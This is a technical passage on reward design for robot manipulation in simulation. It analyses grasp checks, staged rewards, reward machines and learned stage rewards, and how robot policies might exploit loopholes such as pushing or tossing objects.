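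The effect of a grasp check also depends on which rewards require it. For the Lift task, robosuite's documentation lists a bonus for grasping the cube but no grasp condition on the larger reward for lifting it. A policy that raised the cube without gripping it would miss only the grasping bonus during the lift.

### Force and direction

ManiSkill, another simulation benchmark for robot manipulation, uses thresholds for the force and direction of contact. Suppose, for illustration, that each finger must press with at least 0.3 newtons, within 45° of the direction in which the gripper closes. Pads that merely brush the cube fail the check because they press too lightly. A cube lying on top of the fingers also fails, however heavy it is, because it presses at right angles to the closing direction.

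A grip can pass this test and still be too weak to lift the object. Friction from two fingers supports a weight W only if each finger presses with at least

W / (2μ),

where μ is the friction coefficient. For a 100 g block and a coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with about 1 newton, so a grip of 0.3 newtons passes the test and then slips. If the designer raises the threshold to 1 newton, the test rejects a perfectly good grip on a 20 g block, which needs only 0.2 newtons per finger. A fixed threshold cannot suit every object, so designers usually need a height test as well.

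### A gripper closed to the width of the block

A program can also infer a grasp from the position of the gripper's fingers. *Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2022) simulates a Panda arm with two 4 cm blocks in a tray. The tray's edges slope to keep the blocks within reach, but the slope also lets the arm raise a block without gripping it.

The lifting reward checks that the finger positions match those of a gripper closed around the block. The gap between the fingers is too small if the arm pushes the block uphill with a closed gripper, and too large if it pushes with an open one. A gripper commanded to close normally stays 4 cm wide only when something is holding its fingers apart.

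The check doesn't identify what is between the fingers. Both blocks are the same size, so the arm could hold the green block and use it to push the blue one up the slope. The fingers would then be at the right width while the blue block rose. A gripper closing on nothing also passes briefly through the right width. Ablett and colleagues don't report either behaviour. A test for contact with the blue block would make both loopholes harder to exploit.

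They used this reward to train the policies that produced their demonstrations. The success condition for lifting requires only that the block be 6 cm up, not that it be grasped, so it might count a block that the arm had pushed up a slope.

### The thumb and one other finger

A multi-fingered hand has no single closing direction, so designers often require contact from the thumb and at least one other finger. *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows *DexPoint* (2022) in rewarding lifting only when this contact is present. Its system turns videos of human hands into robot motion and uses reinforcement learning for the pick-up.

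In their version, a finger touches the object when its last segment is within 2 mm of the surface. If the thumb and another finger both meet this condition, the lifting reward at height h, in metres, is

- min(2, 100h) up to a height of 2 cm
- 15 − min(5, 10 · rotation error) − min(5, 50 · position error) above 2 cm.

The reward is 1 when the object is raised 1 cm and 2 when it is raised 2 cm. Just above 2 cm, the reward jumps to 11 for an object that has the right orientation but is still 8 cm from its target, and it rises to 15 at the target. This jump strongly rewards lifting the object clear of the table. Above 2 cm, the reward depends on how close the object is to the target pose, so raising it past the target lowers the reward.

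*GOTT* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in a controller that works with several hands. A finger counts as touching when its contact force exceeds 0.05 newtons. The reward is 4 per step for thumb contact and another 4 when at least one other finger touches too, which also enables the lifting reward. The threshold is about a twentieth of the weight of a 100 g object, so the test detects only touch, and the object's height is needed to show that the hand can carry it.

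Neither version checks the direction of contact, so a thumb and index finger placed side by side could push an object up a slope and pass. Both also accept grips with awkwardly bent fingers. When Liu and colleagues removed a separate reward for keeping the parts of the hand close to the object, some fingers bent backwards or into distorted positions. The policy still lifted objects in 76.0% of simulated trials on the hands it had trained with, compared with 78.7% for the full reward. On altered hands it had not trained with, it succeeded in 55.1% of trials, compared with 72.1% for the full reward. A contact test on the front of each fingertip, like the one for pellets in the first section, would rule out such grips more directly.

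### Capping the reward for height

The lifting reward in *GOTT* also has an upper limit:

r_lift = 1[thumb and another finger touch] · min(100h, 5),

where h is the height gained in metres. The reward stops growing at 5 cm. Liu and colleagues say this keeps the hand from gaining extra reward by throwing the object upwards.

A rough calculation shows how much the cap and the gate each contribute. An episode lasts six seconds, or 60 steps. An object thrown 1 m up is in the air for about 0.9 seconds, or nine steps, at an average height of 67 cm. The table compares one such throw with holding the object 5 cm up for the whole episode.

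| Lifting reward | Holding at 5 cm | One throw to 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| No gate and no cap | 300 | About 600 |
| Cap only | 300 | About 45 |
| Gate only | 300 | Almost nothing after release |
| Gate and cap | 300 | Almost nothing after release |

Without the gate or the cap, a single throw would earn twice as much as a steady hold at 5 cm. The gate alone removes nearly all of the reward for a throw, because the fingers don't touch the object in flight. The cap mostly affects the moments before release, when the hand is still touching the object as it swings it upwards. It also removes any reason to lift the object higher than necessary.

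### Contact and height paid separately

Designers sometimes leave out the gate and simply add the terms. Zeng and Xu (2023), in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, asked a language model to write the reward for grasping and lifting a cube in simulation. Apart from a penalty of 10 for collisions, it was

r = −distance + 5 · 1[gripper touches cube] + 2 · max(0, z − 0.01),

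where z is the height of the cube's centre in metres, about 0.025 when the cube is on the floor. The table leaves out the small distance term.

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Cube on the floor, gripper not touching it | 0.03 |
| Cube on the floor, one finger resting on it | 5.03 |
| Cube 10 cm up, pushed up a slope by one finger | 5.23 |
| Cube 10 cm up, firmly gripped | 5.23 |
| Cube 10 cm up after a toss | 0.23 |

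The reward doesn't distinguish a firm grip from a push up a slope. Multiplying the height term by the contact indicator would not change this, since the finger touches the cube in both cases. The multiplier would have to test for a grasp instead. Tossing the cube is unattractive here only because the weight on height is so small. With the weight of 100 per metre that Liu and colleagues use, the reward for a cube 10 cm up in free flight would be about 11.5 per step, more than twice the contact bonus.

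A drawback of the low weight on height is that resting a finger on the cube already earns 96% of the reward for lifting it 10 cm. Zeng and Xu adjusted the weights during training, usually by having the language model rank sample attempts. When the ranking showed nothing to correct, they asked the model which terms to change. In one printed example, its answer was to double the weights for distance, contact and height together. This reduces the relative penalty for collisions but doesn't change the trade-off between touching and lifting.

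They report no exploit in the lifting task. The simulator closed the gripper automatically when it detected a contact force, which made a touch much more likely to become a grasp. With the original weights, three of five runs reached 100% success within 50,000 steps. With adjusted weights, training reached 100% after 19,000 steps on average. Their success condition was also stricter than the reward, because it required the gripper to touch the cube while the cube was off the floor. This rules out resting a finger on the cube or tossing it, but would accept a cube balanced on top of the gripper.

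### What the ablations removed

Most of these checks are supported only by their designers' explanations. The main experimental evidence comes from the ablations in *DexPoint* and *GOTT*, which both removed whole reward terms.

*DexPoint* trained a robot hand to act on point clouds, sets of points in space that describe the surfaces in view. Its ablation compared the full method with versions that lacked either the contact-based reward or a set of computed points showing the robot's own fingers, and with a version that lacked both. The reward mattered more than the computed points. *DexPoint* calls the reward "of vital importance" and says it kept policies from getting stuck in local optima.

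Liu and colleagues trained each version of their reward three times and tested it on three hands.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 78.7% |
| Without the reward for contact | 0.0% |
| Without the reward for lifting | 1.5% |

The second row may say more about the difficulty of finding a gated reward than about the value of the gate. Liu and colleagues changed one term at a time, so the lifting reward presumably still required contact from the thumb and another finger. The hand then earned nothing for a first touch. It also had a reason to leave the object alone, because two further terms reward it for not sliding or turning the object:

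10 · exp(−10 · horizontal shift) + 10 · exp(−rotation).

Nudging the object 2 cm sideways and turning it by 10° lowers the reward by about 3.4 per step. The contact reward adds 8 when the thumb and a finger touch the object, so even a clumsy grasp produces a net gain. Without the contact reward, a clumsy touch only lowers the total. Liu and colleagues reduce this conflict by starting both penalty weights at 2 and raising them to 10 during training, so the same nudge lowers the reward by only about 0.7 per step at first.

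The near-zero result without the lifting reward is less surprising, since no other term in the sum rewards height. Neither experiment removed the gate while keeping the contact and lifting rewards, so neither shows whether the gate prevents the robot from lifting the object without grasping it.

| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Gripper closed to the block's width | Ablett and colleagues say that it prevents pushing up the tray's edge |
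| Contact-based reward in *DexPoint* | Ablation of the whole contact-based design |
| Thumb rule used by Bai and colleagues | No separate test, as their ablations cover other parts of the system |
| Contact reward in *GOTT* | Ablation of the whole term |
| Gate and height cap in *GOTT* | Liu and colleagues explain their purpose |

The checks in robosuite, ManiSkill and Isaac Lab are part of the tasks, so comparing two algorithms on the same task doesn't show what the check contributes.

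### Holding, stillness and release

A success condition can exclude momentary successes by requiring the object to stay in place for some time. For most tasks, Ablett and colleagues required the condition to hold for ten steps, or half a second, so that a block slipping off the one below it would not count as a successful stack. In real-world tests, Liu and colleagues required the hand to lift the object at least 5 cm and keep it stable for at least three seconds. Their controller did this in 90% to 96% of 50 trials on each of three robots.

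To stay above a height threshold for t seconds, a thrown object has to rise

g · t² / 8

above it, where g is 9.8 m/s². For half a second, that is about 31 cm, which a robot arm might manage. For three seconds, it is 11 m. A long hold therefore excludes throws without any contact measurement, but it doesn't exclude a steady scoop.

A hold can also require smooth movement. In a task where the arm only has to move a block, Ablett and colleagues set a minimum speed and a maximum acceleration, and the block must meet both conditions for one second. The acceleration limit is meant to exclude shaking the block or repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. If the limit of 5 is in m/s² and applies in every direction, it also excludes free fall.

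For placing tasks, a success test has to check that the gripper has released the object. Their stacking test requires the upper block to touch the lower one and to touch neither the tray nor the gripper. The gripper condition fixes a flaw in the test of Popov and colleagues, which could count a brick as stacked while the arm still held it.

Checking that an object is grasped cannot replace a test of the task itself, because the grasp may not suit the next part of the task. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a competing method grasped a brush in six of ten trials but never swept with it, because the brush slipped in the loose grip. In another test, randomly chosen grasps secured a power drill in all 20 scenes, but only 35% were in the right place for using the drill.

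### What a strict check costs

Each additional condition makes the first reward harder to find. Suppose that during random exploration the thumb and another finger each touch the object in 5% of steps. If these events are independent, both touch it in only 0.25% of steps. Designers compensate by rewarding contact separately, as in *GOTT*, or by starting the hand close to a grasp.

Bai and colleagues start training with the thumb as close as possible to its intended contact point without touching the object, and they keep the wrist near this starting position. On 40 tasks, the robot reproduced the human's sequence of actions 77.5% of the time. Choosing the starting position by the index finger instead lowered this to 70%, and removing the limit on wrist movement lowered it to 37.5%. These comparisons support starting near a good thumb contact, but they don't test the thumb rule in the reward.

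Strict checks can also reject good solutions. Rimon, Pokorny and Wan's *Geometric Characterization of Two-Finger Basket Grasps of 2-D Objects* analyses grasps in which two fingers form a basket that can safely lift and carry an object. Gravity keeps the object in place, so the fingers don't have to squeeze it. The depth of the basket measures how secure the grasp is. A force-and-direction check could reject such a grasp because the object presses mainly downwards. The thumb rule rejects carrying a bag by its handle with four hooked fingers. Any compulsory grasp check would also rule out the "pushcut" solutions described earlier, even when pushing is the better way to move the object.

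Finally, the check may need measurements that a real robot lacks. Contact data is available directly in simulation, and a policy trained there can run on a real robot without that data if its inputs don't include contact. But the robot may still need to know when it has grasped something, so Liu and colleagues trained a second network that uses recent joint positions, joint commands and the positions of the hand's parts to estimate which fingers are touching the object. The robot starts moving the object once the estimates for the thumb and another finger have stayed above a threshold for several steps.

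Ablett and colleagues' width check is easier to use on a real gripper because it needs only the finger positions. But the lifting reward also needs the block's height, which is harder to obtain outside a simulator.

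## Stage indicators, stalling and stage skipping, from 2021

A grasp check only tests whether the robot has reached one stage of a task. The designer still has to combine the rewards for all the stages, and a poor combination can lead the robot to stop early or skip a stage.

### Four ways to combine stages

Suppose an arm has to pick up a cube and put it down at a goal elsewhere on the table. Let a be the gripper's closeness to the cube and b the cube's closeness to the goal, each from 0 to 1. Let g be 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise. A designer could combine them in four ways:

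- Sum: (a + g + b)/3
- Maximum: the largest of 0.2a, 0.5g and b
- Gated sum: (a + g + g·b)/3
- Product: a·g·b

The table tracks one attempt in which the robot carries the cube and one in which it pushes the cube with closed fingers. Both start with a = b = 0.1.

| State | Sum | Maximum | Gated sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Gripper at the cube | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
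| Carrying: cube gripped | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Carrying: partway, b = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Carrying: held at the goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carrying: released at the goal | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pushing: partway, b = 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pushing: cube at the goal | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |

The pushing attempt earns two thirds of the full reward under the sum and the full reward under the maximum. Under the gated sum and the product, pushing the cube earns nothing beyond the reward for reaching it.

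With the maximum, carrying the cube partway also adds no reward, because b doesn't count until it exceeds 0.5. robosuite's largest-stage rule avoids this by starting each stage's range where the previous one ends. The product gives no guidance before the grasp, so Meta-World multiplies graded scores instead of yes-or-no tests.

Three of the four rules penalise releasing the cube. Under the gated sum, releasing it at the goal lowers the reward from 1 to 0.33, so a policy trained on this reward would keep holding the cube.

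### When a policy moves on

Suppose the current stage pays at most u per step and n steps remain. Staying in it then earns at most

u + γu + … + γⁿ⁻¹u = u(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

If the episode continues after the move and the next stage's reward is always at least u, moving on gives the policy at least as much reward at every remaining step as staying. This holds for any discount and any number of steps. If the next stage's reward is always greater than u, moving on gives more reward than staying.

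MotrixLab's gated sum easily meets this condition. Lifting the cube adds 20 times the maximum reward for approaching it, and the terms for bringing it to its target add more reward, also only while it is raised. The same reward could not train an arm to put the cube back on the table, because the arm would lose the lifting and target terms when it lowered the cube.

The condition assumes that no step between the stages pays less than u. Suppose the move takes m steps that pay only w, and the next stage pays v. Without discounting, moving on earns more only if

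n > m(v − w)/(v − u).

For the Lego arm that did not stack (m = 10, v = 1, w = 0 and u = 0.25), this gives the 13-step limit mentioned earlier. The formula also applies only when the move always succeeds, so an unreliable policy needs a larger difference between the stages.

If success ends the episode, the policy gives up the remaining stage payments in exchange for a bonus B. Finishing now earns more than never finishing if

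B > u(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

The table gives the smallest sufficient bonus for u = 1.

| Steps given up | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.99 | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 39.5 | 50 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 86.6 | 200 |

The policy could also wait for n steps and then finish. This earns u(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿB, so finishing at once is better only if

B > u/(1 − γ),

however long the wait. Without discounting, no bonus is large enough, because every step of waiting adds u and the bonus keeps its full value. In the hovering example from the first section, the best policy would hover until the last moment and then lift the cube.

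SAPIEN's lifting task gives a bonus of 100 and ends once the cube is 2 cm above the table. A cube held just below that height earns almost 1 per step for height and, if the gripper is centred on it, about 1 for closeness. At γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth more than the reward for holding the cube there for up to 68 steps. The bonus would have to exceed 200 to make prompt lifting the best policy. At γ = 0.95, 40 would be enough. The designer therefore has to choose the bonus and the discount together.

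### Cycling between stages

Designers sometimes give a bonus for entering a stage instead of a reward at every step. This removes the reason to stall, but the policy can collect the bonus repeatedly by leaving and re-entering the stage. Suppose an arm earns 1 each time it grips a cube and 5 for placing it. If gripping and releasing takes four steps, a 50-step episode allows about 12 grips, for a return of about 12, while gripping once and placing the cube earns 6.

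The designer can either limit each bonus to once per episode, which requires a record of past bonuses, or subtract the bonus when the arm leaves the stage. Under discounting, plain subtraction still leaves a small net reward. At γ = 0.99, gaining 1 and losing it two steps later is worth about 0.02. Potential-based shaping removes this net reward because it subtracts 0.01 for each step the arm holds the cube.

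### Stage skipping and memory

A robot can also pass ManiSkill's success test for picking and placing by pushing the cube, if the goal is close enough to the table. For success, *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* requires the cube to be within a set distance of the goal and the robot to be still. The code checks for a grasp but leaves the result out of the success condition.

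The success condition could easily include the grasp check when the goal is in the air, because the robot has to hold the cube there anyway. This does not work when the robot has to let go. In the first table, a cube that the arm carried and released has the same values of a, g and b as one that it pushed, so a reward that uses only these values is the same in both cases.

Recording whether the gripper has held the cube would separate these cases, but the arm could then grip the cube briefly, drop it and push it the rest of the way. The designer can prevent this by clearing the record whenever the cube leaves the gripper anywhere other than at the goal. The table shows which attempts each rule would reward for placing the cube.

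| Rule for the placing reward | Carried and released | Gripped, dropped, then pushed | Only pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube is at the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cube is at the goal and in the gripper | No | No | No |
| Cube is at the goal and the gripper has held it before | Yes | Yes | No |
| As above, but a drop elsewhere clears the memory | Yes | No | No |

Memory causes a different problem if the policy and critic cannot observe it, as happened with Meta-World's first reward.

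### Reward machines

A reward machine makes the memory explicit. It has abstract states, rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. After every step, a program lists which facts are true, such as "the cube is in the gripper". These facts and the current abstract state determine the next abstract state. The last rule in the table above needs three abstract states: not gripped, gripped and delivered. Only a release at the goal leads from gripped to delivered, while a release elsewhere leads back to not gripped.

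In 2021, Camacho, Varley and colleagues gave the policy the reward machine's state as an additional input in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*. They built each machine from demonstrations, linking two abstract states whenever one directly followed the other. An abstract state d moves from the goal in the resulting graph has potential γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor, and potential-based shaping turns these potentials into a reward for each move. With their discount factor of 0.7, the rewards for stacking two blocks are as follows.

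| Move | Before: both blocks on the table, d = 2 | Before: one block in the gripper, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One move closer to the goal | 0 | 0 |
| No change of abstract state | −0.147 | −0.21 |
| One move further away | Not possible | −0.357 |

The reward function penalizes both stalling and moving back, so a policy cannot gain reward by cycling. The best policy receives exactly zero reward, which Camacho and colleagues argue makes the network's training more stable.

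The simulated arm chose a point in a camera image and a pick or place action, so a single action could complete a stage. With two identical red blocks, the shaped reward alone did not produce a good policy. The network predicted similar returns for picking and placing, and the arm sometimes tried to pick up a second block while already holding one. Adding the abstract state as an input solved this. The extra input mattered mainly when the current stage was hard to tell from the image. The shaped reward was enough by itself when the blocks differed in size, or when they changed colour once the gripper held one.

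In a longer task with three blocks and three bins, the full method needed about 2,000 training steps to reach an acceptable success rate, while the shaped reward alone took 10,000. The abstract state with a sparse reward did not produce a good policy.

These machines did not use memory, because the current facts alone determined each abstract state. Camacho and colleagues assume that the task does not depend on history, and suggest other ways to build machines for tasks that do. Their experiments therefore support telling the policy which stage it is in, but do not test whether memory prevents stage skipping.

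### ManiSkill's stacking reward

ManiSkill's stacking task uses only the current state and handles letting go with a separate stage. The arm has to put a red cube on a green one, both 4 cm wide, within 50 steps. According to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, the last condition in this list that holds sets the reward:

1. Always: 2 · (1 − tanh(5 · distance from gripper to red cube))
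2. The gripper holds the red cube: 4 + 1 − tanh(5 · distance from red cube to its place)
3. The red cube is on the green one: 6 + (release + stillness)/2
4. Success: 8

The release term is the fraction by which the gripper is open, or 1 if it no longer holds the cube. The stillness term is 1 − tanh(10v + ω), where v is the cube's speed in m/s and ω its rotation speed in rad/s. Success requires the red cube to be on the green one, almost motionless and no longer held by the gripper.

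| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the red cube | 0.48 |
| Open gripper around the cube | 2.00 |
| Cube gripped, 20 cm from its place | 4.24 |
| Cube gripped, 2 cm above its place | 4.90 |
| Cube in place, still gripped, motionless | 6.75 |
| Cube in place, released, moving at 5 cm/s | 6.77 |
| Cube in place, released, motionless | 8.00 |

The fifth row assumes a Panda gripper, which opens to 8 cm and is therefore half open when it holds a 4 cm cube. The fingers cannot open further while they grip the cube, so the release term stays at 0.5 and gives no guidance towards letting go. It jumps to 1 only on release.

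The reward is at most 2, 5 and 7 in the first three stages and at least 4, 6 and 8, respectively, in the stages that follow them. It therefore meets the moving-on condition as long as the episode continues after success. If success ended the episode and the discount were 0.8, the final reward would have to exceed 6.75/0.2 ≈ 34 to make prompt release the best choice.

As in robosuite's stacking task, releasing the cube at the end is risky for an unskilled policy. If the arm cannot recover a fallen cube, its reward is at most 2 per step, so releasing the cube raises the expected return only if the release succeeds more than 79% of the time.

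The test for a stacked cube accepts a horizontal offset of up to 3.3 cm, at which the cube would fall once the gripper let go. The requirements for release and stillness prevent such a stack from counting as a success, but the arm can still earn more than 6 per step by holding the cube there. The third stage does not require a grasp either, so the arm would earn the same reward if the cube reached the top without being grasped.

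### DrS: learning the reward within each stage

A designer can specify only the stage tests and let a program learn the guidance between them. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) trains a small neural network for each stage, called a discriminator, to distinguish attempts that got past that stage from attempts that did not.

Earlier imitation methods trained a discriminator to distinguish the robot's behaviour from demonstrations. As the robot improved, the two became indistinguishable, so the finished discriminator was of little use for training a new robot. Training the discriminator to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones avoids this problem, because they remain different however good the policy becomes.

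DrS labels each attempt by the highest stage it reached. For picking and placing, the stages are 0 (not gripped), 1 (gripped), 2 (at the goal) and 3 (at the goal with everything still).

| Attempt | Highest stage | Example for discriminator 0 | Example for discriminator 1 | Example for discriminator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never grips the object | 0 | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Grips it and drops it | 1 | Positive | Negative | Negative |
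| Reaches the goal but keeps moving | 2 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Succeeds | 3 | Positive | Positive | Positive |

A failed attempt can still provide good examples for an early stage. Each attempt's label applies to all its states, including clumsy movements before the grasp, so a discriminator needs many attempts to learn which states tend to lead to later stages.

The reward for a state in stage k is

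R = k + α · tanh(output of discriminator k), with α = 1/3.

The reward is between −0.33 and 0.33 in stage 0 and between 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1. These ranges stay separate for any α below 1/2, so this reward also meets the moving-on condition.

The policy and the discriminators train together on one set of objects. The discriminators then stay fixed, and a new policy learns from scratch on different objects. Mu and colleagues tested this on three ManiSkill task families, with five training runs per reward.

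| Task | Objects for learning the reward | New objects | Result against the human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 74 | About 1,600 | Comparable |
| Turn a tap | 10 | 50 | Comparable |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 doors | 6 doors | No claim of comparable performance |

The learned reward beat a reward of k alone on all three tasks, so the guidance within each stage helped. Two other reward-learning methods had no success on the new objects.

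On picking and placing, the learned reward still worked with two stages instead of three, though training took longer. With one stage, it failed on new objects. Relaxing the stage test for "at the goal" from 2.5 cm to 5 or 10 cm, while keeping the success condition at 2.5 cm, made little difference. Adding up the outputs of all the discriminators worked much worse than using only the current stage's.

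### How much design work DrS saves

Mu and colleagues compare the work involved in designing the cabinet reward.

| | Human-written reward | DrS |
|---|---|---|
| Code | More than 100 lines | 7 lines |
| Parameters to tune | More than 20 | 1 |
| Parts to design | About ten reward terms | Two yes-or-no tests |
| Design time | More than a month, according to ManiSkill's authors | Not reported |

The human-written code shows why this takes so long. Until the door is open far enough, the reward includes up to 1.5 for opening it quickly. The next stage removes that term, adds 2 and penalises movement. The designers therefore add another 1.5 at this stage to replace the lost speed reward. Without this correction, reaching the stage could add as little as 0.5, minus the movement penalty.

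The comparison somewhat overstates the saving. The grasp test and the success condition already existed in ManiSkill, and DrS has to train a policy on the first set of objects to obtain the reward. DrS can run without demonstrations, but these results used 100 or 200 per task family, generated by a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues also based the comparison on the cabinet task, the only one on which they do not claim to match the human-written reward.

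DrS does not prevent stage skipping. The cabinet code treats the grasp stage as passed whenever the door is open. This lets the robot release the handle without falling back a stage, but it also gives the robot the same credit if it opened the door without gripping the handle. Mu and colleagues removed all single-door cabinets from the task because the robot could open them by kicking the side of the door.

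### STARE: stages from simulator rules

Stage rewards can also help fine-tune vision-language-action models. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) detects stages with rules based on the simulator's measurements. In a pick-and-place task, the grasp stage begins when the gripper reaches the object, the transport stage when the object rises above a small height, and the placing stage when the object comes close to the goal.

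Each stage has the potential

Φ = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − d/D))),

where d is the distance that the stage should reduce and D is a typical length, such as the object's width. STARE uses Φ for potential-based shaping of the task's sparse reward.

The formula contains no offset for later stages, so entering one can lower the reward. With the gripper centred on the object, the grasp potential is 0.73. When the object leaves the table, the transport stage begins with d equal to D, which gives a potential of 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the reward for this successful lift is 0.99 · 0.5 − 0.73 ≈ −0.24. This penalty does not change which policy is best, provided the final potential is zero, but it discourages the lift until the policy has learned what follows. Adding the stage number to Φ would make the reward for the same step positive.

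The policies still learned well. Xu and colleagues compared STARE with RL4VLA, a reinforcement-learning baseline that fine-tunes the same OpenVLA model, using 300 test episodes per task.

| ManiSkill task | RL4VLA | With STARE's stage rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Pull a cube | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| Stack a cube | 64.0% | 92.7% |
| Stand a peg upright | 32.0% | 89.7% |

The gains were largest on the tasks that require precision at the end. With a different starting model, π0.5, success rose over that model's own baseline from 72.3% to 80.7% on stacking and from 58.0% to 75.3% on the peg task, but fell by 0.6 points on pulling. When Xu and colleagues switched off the stage reward for placing the cube or turning the peg upright, success fell by more than 20 points. Switching it off for reaching or grasping reduced success by less.

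### Stages from video, and what happens when the detector errs

STARE's rules need exact object positions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, use camera images instead. For each task, a vision-language model divides 30 expert videos into K stages. A smaller network learns from these labels to detect the current stage k, and another estimates the progress p within it, from 0 to 1. The reward is

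R = (k + p)/K before success, and 1 after success.

With four stages, an arm halfway through stage 1 earns 0.375. Each stage starts at the highest reward of the previous one, so advancing never lowers the reward if the estimates are right. However, the last stage also reaches 1 when p = 1, so a robot that appears to have finished earns as much as one that has succeeded and has no incentive to correct the last small error.

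A detection error does more harm here than in STARE. With four stages, an error that places the arm one stage ahead adds 0.25 to the reward at every step while it lasts. Under potential-based shaping, the false changes at the start and end of an error almost cancel.

Yang and colleagues therefore added several checks. If the camera images look too unfamiliar, the detected stage returns to 0. A separate test can set the progress estimate to 0. These checks limit false rewards, but they can penalise a sound method that the experts never used. If an arm in stage 3 of 4 moves into an unfamiliar position, its reward can drop from at least 0.75 to at most 0.25, even if it still holds the object securely.

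Another network has to detect a stable grasp in the images before the detector can move past the grasp stage. When Yang and colleagues removed this check in two Meta-World tasks, the reward moved to the next stage too early, and the arm often travelled to the goal with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. They call this "stage leakage". It is the clearest experimental evidence here that a faulty stage test can teach a policy to skip a stage, though they describe the behaviour without counting how often it occurred.

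They compared their reward with ManiSkill's human-written one on three tasks, using the best version of each policy.

| Task | Learned from video | Human-written | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a cube | 95.9% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Push a cube | 94.3% | 93.1% | 0% |
| Pick up a cube | 63.2% | 96.1% | 1.0% |

The learned reward matched the human-written one when the arm only had to push or pull, but fell 33 points short when the arm had to grasp. The gripper occupies only a small part of the image, so the network may not have detected whether the fingers held the cube. Yang and colleagues did not use the method to train a real arm, only to score recorded videos of one. It gave low rewards when the robot dropped an object, while two other visual reward models kept giving high ones.

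The method also assumes that the stages occur in roughly the same order each time. A reward machine can allow several routes to the goal, such as filling three bins in any order, but someone has to provide tests for the facts it uses.

*DenseReward* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model to recognise failures as well as progress. The model receives a short sequence of images and returns a reward between 0 and 1. The reward should rise as the robot moves through the phases and fall after a mistake the robot cannot undo, such as dropping the object. When the reward falls, the model must also output the cause, such as a missed grasp, a collision or a fall.

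## Rewards for spinning an object continuously in the hand, from 2022

Turning an object continuously in the hand, as a person does with a screwdriver, has no final state for staged rewards to lead towards. The designer instead chooses an axis and rewards the hand at every step for how fast the object rotates about it, measured as angular velocity in radians per second.

Unlike some rewards for reaching a target orientation, this one gives nothing for holding the object still. The policy also doesn't need the object's orientation. But the reward can favour spinning the object too fast for the hand to keep hold of it.

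### Five terms for turning an object with the fingertips

Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation*, trained a simulated Allegro hand to turn cylinders about a vertical axis k, using only its fingertips. The reward was

r = clip(ω · k, −0.5, 0.5) − 0.3‖q − q₀‖² − 0.3‖v‖² − 0.1‖τ‖² − 2 τ · q̇,

where ω is the object's angular velocity, v its linear velocity, q the joint angles, q₀ their starting values, τ the joint torques and q̇ the joint speeds. The clip replaces any value outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5 with the nearer limit. (The appendix prints a minus sign in both the penalties and their weights, which would turn them into rewards, so one of the two is presumably a misprint.)

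| Term | Behaviour it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Clipped rotation speed | Spinning as fast as possible without a stable hold |
| Distance from the starting pose | An unnatural motion in which the fingers never let go and grip again |
| Object's linear velocity | Moving the object about instead of turning it in place |
| Torque and work | Forceful, jerky movements that transfer badly to a real hand |

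If all 16 joints are 0.2 radians from their starting angles, the pose penalty is 0.19 per step, more than a third of the largest rotation reward. Fingers that stay on the object while it turns move further from where they started, so the penalty encourages the policy to release the object and move the fingers back.

The penalty on linear velocity, by contrast, hardly discourages slow drift. An object moving at 1 cm/s reduces the reward by 0.00003 per step. Drift matters mainly because the episode ends if the object sinks too low, which forfeits all later reward.

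### Why a flick earns no more than a steady turn

The policy acts 20 times a second. Suppose a single joint drives the object with a torque of 0.1 newton metres, moving at 0.2 rad/s in a steady turn and 2 rad/s in a flick. The table leaves out the smaller penalties.

| One step | Steady turn | Flick |
|---|---|---|
| Object's speed | 0.5 rad/s | 5 rad/s |
| Angle turned | 1.4° | 14° |
| Rotation reward without the clip | 0.5 | 5 |
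| Rotation reward with the clip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Work penalty | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Total with the clip | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Turning the object steadily by 14° takes the hand ten steps and yields a total reward of 4.6. The flick yields 0.1, and the hand still has to catch the object afterward.

The clip at 0.5 rad/s doesn't prevent faster rotation. On a real hand, the policy turned heavy objects at about 0.8 rad/s. When the speed fluctuates, a higher average can earn more reward, because only steps at 0.5 rad/s or faster earn the full amount.

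The clip also limits how much reward the hand loses by turning the object backwards. Five steps forwards at 0.5 rad/s and one step back at 2.5 rad/s leave the object where it started, but they earn 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 before penalties. Six steps forwards at 0.5 rad/s earn 3, so the best policy keeps turning the object forwards, but an unskilled policy could learn to rock it back and forth. Qi and colleagues don't report this behaviour.

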